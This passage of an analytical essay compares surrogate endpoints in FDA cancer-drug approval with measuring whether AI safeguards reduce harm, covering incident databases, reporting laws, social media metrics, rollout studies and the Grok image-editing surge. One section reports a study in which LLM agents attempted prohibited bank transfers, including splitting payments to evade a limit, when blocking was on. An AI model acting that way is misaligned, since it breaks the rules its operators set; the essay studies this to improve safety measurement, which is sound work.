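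The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine became permanent without evidence that patients lived longer or better. RAPS (2024), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 14 of the 29 had improved survival. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023. Only 19 rested on survival, while 28 rested on surrogates, as the original approvals had, and the FDA made one despite a negative trial.

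Results over a longer period are similar. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers approvals from 1992 to 2022 and reports that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials found a survival benefit.

A drug may extend survival even if a trial finds no survival benefit. Many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. Some trials are also too small to detect a modest benefit. But AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) notes that the 43% may be too high, since a statistically significant improvement can be too small to matter to patients.

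### The cost of waiting

The strongest defence of accelerated approval is that patients also die while regulators wait for better evidence. Naci and colleagues studied 90 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020 and about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They estimated that early access gave these patients about 76,000 additional years of life by the end of 2022, or roughly five months each on average.

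Three of the 90 approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the total gain in years of life. Another 41 produced none, and four appear to have shortened lives. About 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts commonly treat as good value.

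A larger estimate, covering Americans of all ages, is that about 911,000 patients gained 263,000 years of life. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, an article defending the programme, gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 years under different assumptions. Johnson & Johnson, which has an obvious interest in faster approvals, promotes the 263,000 figure in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. Still, that figure works out at about three and a half months per patient, less than Naci and colleagues found. Two groups with different outlooks therefore agree that the overall gain was substantial.

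Whether to approve a drug early on the basis of a surrogate depends on how likely the surrogate is to be right and how much patients would gain or lose in each case. For example, a drug might add six months to each patient's life if the surrogate is right and take away one month if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that the surrogate is right, early approval is better on average when 6*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 14%. If the drug would take away six months when the surrogate is wrong, *p* has to be above 50%. A weak surrogate can therefore be good enough for a dying patient with no other treatment but not nearly good enough for a healthy person taking a drug to prevent disease. The calculation leaves out money and any better treatment the patient gives up.

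### Later changes to the rules

In late 2022 the US Congress strengthened the requirement to confirm the benefits of drugs given accelerated approval. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants that approval. This matters because patients are less willing to join a trial, and risk getting a placebo, once they can get the drug from a doctor. Companies must also report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

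The FDA set out its approach in a draft guidance, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024). RAPS quotes the agency's later definition of "underway", which requires the trial to have a realistic completion date, enough progress to suggest that the company will meet it, and at least some enrolled patients. The FDA had not published a final version of the 2024 guidance by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

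Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since then. The FDA had started seeking more withdrawals before the new law, and most companies withdrew voluntarily when asked. When the maker of the cancer drug Pepaxto objected, withdrawal took seven months under the new procedure, compared with 30 months in an earlier dispute over a drug to prevent premature birth.

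In February 2026 the FDA said it would normally require one main trial for a new drug instead of two, as The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports. The effect on cancer drugs will probably be small, because the agency already approved many of them after a single trial. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that the policy can also apply to approvals based on surrogates. If companies run fewer trials, researchers will have fewer results for checking whether surrogates work.

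Many drugs also fall outside the stricter rules. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades, in which most of the FDA's decisions were regular approvals that expanded a drug's use on the basis of a surrogate. These approvals don't carry the same obligation to confirm the benefit.

### Applying the tests to AI safeguards

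Kaur uses surrogate endpoints to argue that an AI safety test supports a claim about harm only if its results predict harm in the population that matters. Medicine built much of its present system after disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and Kaur thinks it would be cheaper for AI developers to adopt similar methods before a disaster. The terms carry over fairly easily:

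| In medicine | For AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A new or stronger safeguard, such as a filter |
| Surrogate | Coverage, or the share of test attacks that the safeguard stops |
| True outcome | Harm, such as money lost to fraud |
| One trial | A rollout that leaves a comparison group without the safeguard |
| Many trials | Rollouts of different safeguards by different developers |

Coverage fails Prentice's equation as a way to compare safeguards. The equation requires two products with the same coverage to have the same rate of harm, whichever safeguard they use. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards all had full coverage, but the share of attacks they let through ranged from 3% to 75%.

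The share of test attacks that a safeguard stops is a better candidate, but it still doesn't capture part of the safeguard's effect on harm. Two filters that stop the same number of attacks will prevent different amounts of harm if one blocks people who can easily switch to another model. The surrogate paradox is also possible. Suppose a filter refuses nearly all questions about software flaws and so prevents 10 break-ins. If it also stops defenders from fixing flaws that lead to 15 others, it improves the test score but increases the number of break-ins by five.

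Trial-level validation would be more realistic. Researchers would collect data on many rollouts, plot each safeguard's effect on the test score against its effect on harm, and calculate *R*². No public dataset of this kind appears to exist. Kaur found that developers rarely publish even their test results in enough detail. Developers also have no shared record of the harm that followed. A handful of rollouts would be too few. If ten rollouts gave an *R*² of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.86. With 50 rollouts and the same *R*², it would still run from 0.28 to 0.68.

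The rollouts would also be harder to interpret than drug trials, because a blocked user can move into the comparison group. Drug trials rarely have this problem, since treating one patient doesn't usually affect another's health. Suppose a developer protects half of its accounts, and users make 100 harmful requests from each half. The safeguard blocks 80 requests in the protected half, but 60 of those are answered when users retry from unprotected accounts. The protected accounts then receive 20 harmful answers and the unprotected accounts receive 160. The safeguard appears to cut harmful answers by 88%, although the total has fallen by only 10%, from 200 to 180.

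A deeper difference is that when attackers find a new way around an AI safeguard, its score on last year's test stays the same. Diseases adapt too, but when HIV becomes resistant to a drug, the amount of virus in the blood rises, so the surrogate reveals the failure. A relationship between safeguard test scores and harm that held across 50 past rollouts could disappear within weeks of a new jailbreak. Developers would have to keep checking test scores against actual harm, which doctors don't have to do for cholesterol. The comparison with medicine is closer for accidental harm, because nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard.

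For the rarest harms, there are no outcomes to check a stand-in measure against. The closest medical case is an extremely rare disease such as Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart and muscles and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The FDA twice turned down a drug for it, then granted accelerated approval in September 2025 with knee strength as the surrogate. Doctors can at least follow those patients and see how they do. An AI developer that wants to prevent an engineered pandemic has no past cases to follow, so it has to argue from how the safeguard works and what attackers would need to do.

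The argument that waiting for proof can do harm has opposite implications for two decisions about AI filters. When a developer is deciding whether to add a filter to a model that people already use, weak evidence is often enough, because waiting could leave them unprotected and an ineffective filter may do little damage beyond some unnecessary refusals. When the developer is deciding whether a filter makes a dangerous new model safe to release, a misleading test score could expose many people to harm. Unlike most cancer patients who take an unproven drug, the victims of an AI-assisted attack have not agreed to the risk.

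A regulator could copy accelerated approval and accept a test score provisionally, on condition that the developer has begun a study of actual harm and set a date for finishing it. The FDA's experience suggests that the regulator would also need to refuse to accept a second proxy as confirmation, and be able to act quickly if the study fails. Even then, it could not withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

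## Measuring harm directly

A regulator that accepts a test score until a study of actual harm is complete needs a way to measure that harm. The main options are to count incidents in the news, require companies to report incidents, and survey people about harm they have experienced. All three can reveal harm that a coverage figure doesn't show. But each misses a lot, and an incident count can rise even as AI systems become safer.

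### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether to include it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the database's total for 2025 as 362 incidents, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather cases from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

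Incident counts measure harm poorly because incidents vary so much in size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. On that list, a fake poster announcing an actor's death counts as one incident, and so does the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by Discord's automated moderation system.

The count also depends on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of fake election videos there, then searched the local press for earlier cases, and warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Editors also add some cases years after the event, so the totals for past years keep changing.

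Even a consistent count would combine three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The table shows four hypothetical ways to get a 55% rise in recorded incidents.

| Amount of use | Harm per use | Share of harms recorded | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 55% | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Doubles | Down 22% | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Doubles | Halves | Up 55% | Unchanged |
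| Doubles | Unchanged | Down 22% | Doubles |

The OECD (2025) says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. More attention probably raises the share of harms recorded. The falling share of news is weak evidence that AI is getting safer, because more news about product launches would also lower it.

### Correcting for use

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based count of incidents against a better one. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions.

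The two series also rose and fell at different times. Their correlation was 0.12, so the news-based count accounted for only about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Allowing for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant. The state's figures are also an imperfect measure of danger, because they include minor scrapes and crashes that another driver caused.

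Mileage data let us calculate an incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, recorded incidents stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incident count reflects growing use rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27).

There is no public measure of chatbot use comparable to mileage for cars, so researchers have to estimate it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, did this for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined estimates of the number of chatbot users with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often a chatbot encouraged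 self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up about 70% |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful responses grew. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which would have suggested that harm was growing much faster. Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in their result. When they allowed for error in their inputs, 59% of their simulations showed use growing and harm per use falling, while 10% showed both growing. The rest were inconclusive.

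The totals are probably too high because OpenAI's test conversations were unusually difficult. More seriously, the fall from 60% to 33% comes from the test scores themselves. The calculation assumes that better scores meant better responses in real conversations, so it can't be used to check whether they did.

The method works worst for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and their failures usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

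### Mandatory reports and developers' reports

Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote at the governor's request, argued for a system to report harmful events because even perfectly designed safety policies won't prevent every serious harm. Existing regulators could then deal with many of the problems the system revealed.

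The laws passed so far are narrower than that. The table follows Mengesha and colleagues' summary.

| | EU AI Act | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A handful of developers of the most advanced models |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, under a definition that excludes many harms | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control of a model |
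| Who receives the reports | National authorities for high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | State authorities |

Neither law requires authorities to publish the individual reports, and the EU's authorities don't have to combine theirs. California's law normally wouldn't cover a pensioner's loss of savings to a voice-cloning scam. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer might never learn of the crime.

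Companies also have a reason not to look closely for harm. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, notes that companies need to catalogue accidents to make better products, but that product liability makes this difficult because the records could help someone sue them. McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, suggests that governments could start with the AI systems they use themselves.

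Developers publish some accounts of deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Such reports contain details that no outsider could have collected, including which parts of an attack the model carried out. But they cover only misuse that the developer detected on its own service and chose to disclose.

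Counts of detected misuse are hard to interpret for the same reason. If 1,000 people misuse a model each month, a developer with no monitoring would report zero. A developer that catches 400 of them might catch 600 with better monitoring, which would raise the count by 50% with no change in misuse.

### Three measures of harm on social media

Social media companies have worked on this problem longer than AI developers have, and they have at least three measures. One is the *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts that the platform found before a user reported them. Another is *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts, which a company estimates by checking a random sample. The third is a survey asking users what they have experienced.

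Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published the first two for Instagram in its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2021. That year it also surveyed Instagram users about their experiences over the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described the survey to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (Horwitz, 2023) reported the results.

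| Measure, Instagram, 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed bullying and harassment posts that Instagram found first | 83% |
| Views that were of bullying or harassment | 0.05% to 0.06% |
| Users under 16 who had a bad experience from seeing hostility over someone's race, religion or identity | 26% in a week |
| Users under 16 who received unwanted sexual advances | 13% in a week |

The first figure suggests that Instagram was catching most bullying, and the second suggests that hardly any remained. The survey suggests that many teenagers had bad experiences in an ordinary week. Béjar argued that Meta's rules were too narrow to capture what upset people. Meta replied that prevalence differs from users' perceptions, and that the survey had not defined an unwanted advance precisely.

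Arithmetic explains part of the gap. If 0.055% of views show bullying, and these views are spread evenly, someone who views 550 posts in a week has a 26% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99945⁵⁵⁰), so both figures could be accurate. Prevalence measures the share of views that show harmful content, but a teenager may see hundreds of posts a week, and one can be enough to do harm. Unwanted advances often arrive in private messages, which a sample of posts misses.

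The proactive rate is the least informative of the three because its denominator leaves out every post that nobody caught. In 2021 Facebook reported a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech. Seetharaman, Horwitz and Scheck (2021), in *Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform*, reported an internal estimate that the company was removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. They also found that Facebook had made changes that reduced user complaints, which raised the proactive rate without improving detection. Facebook objected that the estimate left out posts it had made less visible, and that prevalence was the better measure.

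An AI developer could use the same three measures, and the survey would probably add the most. Each month, the developer could ask a random sample of users whether a chatbot had given them dangerous advice or made a crisis worse. The survey would miss people harmed by someone else's use of the model, such as fraud victims, and users who wanted the harmful answer would have no reason to complain. To measure those harms, researchers would have to survey the general public.

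### The statistical case for coverage

The many problems with direct measures of harm are a good argument for measuring what organisations do instead. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) worked out how much data each approach needs, using heart attacks as an example. Trials had shown that four kinds of drug, including aspirin, prevent deaths after a heart attack. Mant and Hicks estimated that using all four as fully as possible could cut the death rate from 30% to 14%.

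They imagined two hospitals with identical patients. One used none of the drugs, and 30% of its patients died. The other used them 31% as much as it could have, and 25% died. An assessor would need the records of about 1,350 patients from each hospital (three years of admissions) to detect the difference from deaths, but only 27 from each to detect it from the treatment given.

A standard formula shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

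*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so small differences need a lot of data. Detecting the 5-percentage-point difference in deaths takes about 1,250 patients, while detecting the 31-point difference in treatment takes about 17 (Mant and Hicks used a more cautious method). The contrast is even greater for smaller improvements. To detect a fall in deaths from 30% to 29%, which would save one life for every 100 patients, an assessor would need 73 years of data on deaths but only four months on treatment.

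The same formula applies to AI. Suppose one in 1,000 users of a service falls victim to fraud each year, and a safeguard cuts this by 20%. Detecting the change would take about 350,000 users with the safeguard and as many without it. If the harm affected one in a million, each group would need about 350 million users. By contrast, an auditor could distinguish a company with 90% safeguard coverage from one with 70% by checking about 60 conversations from each.

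The main obstacle to measuring common harms is that nobody records which users were harmed. Sample size is less of a problem, because large AI services have hundreds of millions of users. For rare harms, however, even perfect records would contain too few cases.

Process measures have other advantages. Outcomes depend partly on how ill patients are, as Donabedian pointed out, and Mant's *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) adds that they also depend on how staff collect the data and on influences outside medicine, such as poverty. A hospital that learns it gives too little aspirin also knows what to fix, whereas it would still have to find the cause of a high death rate.

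This argument relies on earlier trials that showed the drugs work. Mant and Hicks say that monitoring a process is inappropriate without evidence that it improves outcomes. They also acknowledge that death rates can reflect factors their method ignores, such as the skill of the team that treats cardiac arrests. The evidence for surgical checklists was weaker, and Ontario hospitals reported at least 98% compliance with them without a clear fall in deaths. Most AI safeguards are more like the checklists than aspirin, because nobody has measured their effect on harm.

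### Harms that have not happened

Unprecedented catastrophes provide no past outcomes to count. If the yearly risk were constant, five years without a catastrophe would rule out only risks above 45% a year, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without one, and AI systems would have changed many times before then. Evidence about what models try to do is available much sooner.

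An experiment with AI agents shows how an absence of harm can be misleading. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open-weight models control of a simulated bank account. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one version of the test, the software blocked prohibited transfers, while in another it recorded them but let them through.

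With blocking on, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of the tasks that required some arithmetic first. The simulation assumed perfect blocking, so every attempt failed and a count of completed violations would have been zero. When the model had no tools and could only reply in text, it never broke the rules.

With blocking off, the model completed violations in 41% of those tasks. Yu, Carroll and Bentley interpret the gap between 82% and 41% as violations the safeguard suppressed. That doesn't follow, because nothing was blocked when the 41% was measured. They attribute the gap partly to limits on execution, but don't explain why those limits would stop so many transfers. The prompts were also designed to cause failures, and both models are old, so neither percentage is a guide to how current agents behave at work.

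The 82% is still informative because a safeguard may later fail. Suppose one agent attempts a violation in 820 of every 1,000 tasks, but a safeguard stops 99.9% of its attempts, so it completes about 0.8 violations. Another agent has no safeguard but attempts only one violation per 1,000 tasks. Their records of harm look almost the same, but the first agent would complete 820 violations if its safeguard stopped working. Developers should therefore count blocked attempts as well as completed ones.

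*Near-miss reporting* applies this idea to whole organisations. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from American pilots and other aviation workers. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed something weeks earlier, but the company's leaders did not know its significance.

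Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they provide data sooner. However, a rise in reports may only mean that staff are more willing to report. The events counted also have to resemble the disaster in question, and the injuries BP counted at Texas City were unlike the explosion there.

### Studies that link safeguards to harm

The best way to find out whether a safeguard reduces harm is to introduce it in some places before others. A developer could divide its market into regions and add the safeguard to one region a month, in random order. During the rollout, some regions would have the safeguard and others would not, so a new model or a seasonal rise in fraud would affect both groups. American states created similar variation by passing seat belt laws in different years, and Cohen and Einav used it to estimate the laws' effect.

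Regions are usually better than individual accounts for this purpose, because a blocked user can open a second account more easily than they can appear to be in another country. Delaying protection for some people raises an ethical problem if the safeguard is likely to work, but less of one if the developer couldn't have introduced it everywhere at once.

If a service introduces a safeguard for all its users on the same day, researchers can compare the change in harm there with the change on a similar service that didn't add it. For example, fraud reports might fall from 1,000 to 700 a month on the protected service and from 1,000 to 900 on the other. Looking only at the protected service, researchers would attribute a 30% reduction to the safeguard. But reports would probably have fallen by about 10% anyway, as they did on the second service, so the estimated effect is about 22% (1 − 700/900).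 That estimate would be too high if some fraudsters moved to the second service, so researchers should also check the combined total.

Without a comparison, the results are hard to trust. Abraham and colleagues tested whether deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database fell after various policies began. Adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, they found that incidents fell sharply after a TikTok policy in August 2020 but did not fall, and sometimes rose, after later government measures such as the EU AI Act. They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them.

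That conclusion is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it. The database contained hardly any deepfake incidents before 2023, so a few news stories could have produced the apparent effect in 2020. The later measures coincided with the arrival of much better image generators, and incidents might have risen faster without the measures.

A single good study would establish what one safeguard did in one setting. Trial-level validation needs many such studies.

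### Restrictions on Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many used it to undress women in pictures or put them in bikinis, causing visible harm on a large scale. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 (other accounts give 8 January) and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January.

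The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images of men, women and children at just over three million in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Nearly two million of those showed women, which is closer to the Times's figure.

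The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains how the centre reached its figure. The centre used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images. It found 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. That implies about 23,000 images of that kind among the 4.6 million. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and classification mistakes could put the true number outside it.

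These figures measure harm much more directly than a coverage figure would, since a sexualised image of a real person harms that person when it appears on a public platform. They don't show how many people were harmed, because one person could appear in many images.

Both estimates describe the surge before the main restrictions, so they can't show how well the restrictions worked. *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), a second-hand summary of the newspaper's reporting, says that the increase slowed after the first restriction but didn't stop. Even a precise count wouldn't establish what caused the slowdown, because governments had also opened investigations, the public was angry, and some users had probably grown bored.

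X could separate these explanations with its own records. The first restriction applied only to free accounts, so X could estimate how much of the blocked activity moved to paid ones. Suppose free accounts had been making 300,000 sexualised images a day and paid accounts 100,000. If free accounts then made none and paid accounts rose to 180,000, about 27% of the blocked activity would have moved, assuming that paid use would otherwise have stayed level. The daily total would have fallen by 55%.

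The second restriction targeted particular edits, so harmless edits could serve as the comparison. If sexualised edits fell by 80% the following week and harmless ones by 50%, declining interest would explain part of the drop, and the restriction's estimated effect would be a 60% reduction (1 − 0.2/0.5). Outsiders can attempt the same calculation with public posts, but they can't see images that people made privately or with another company's tool.
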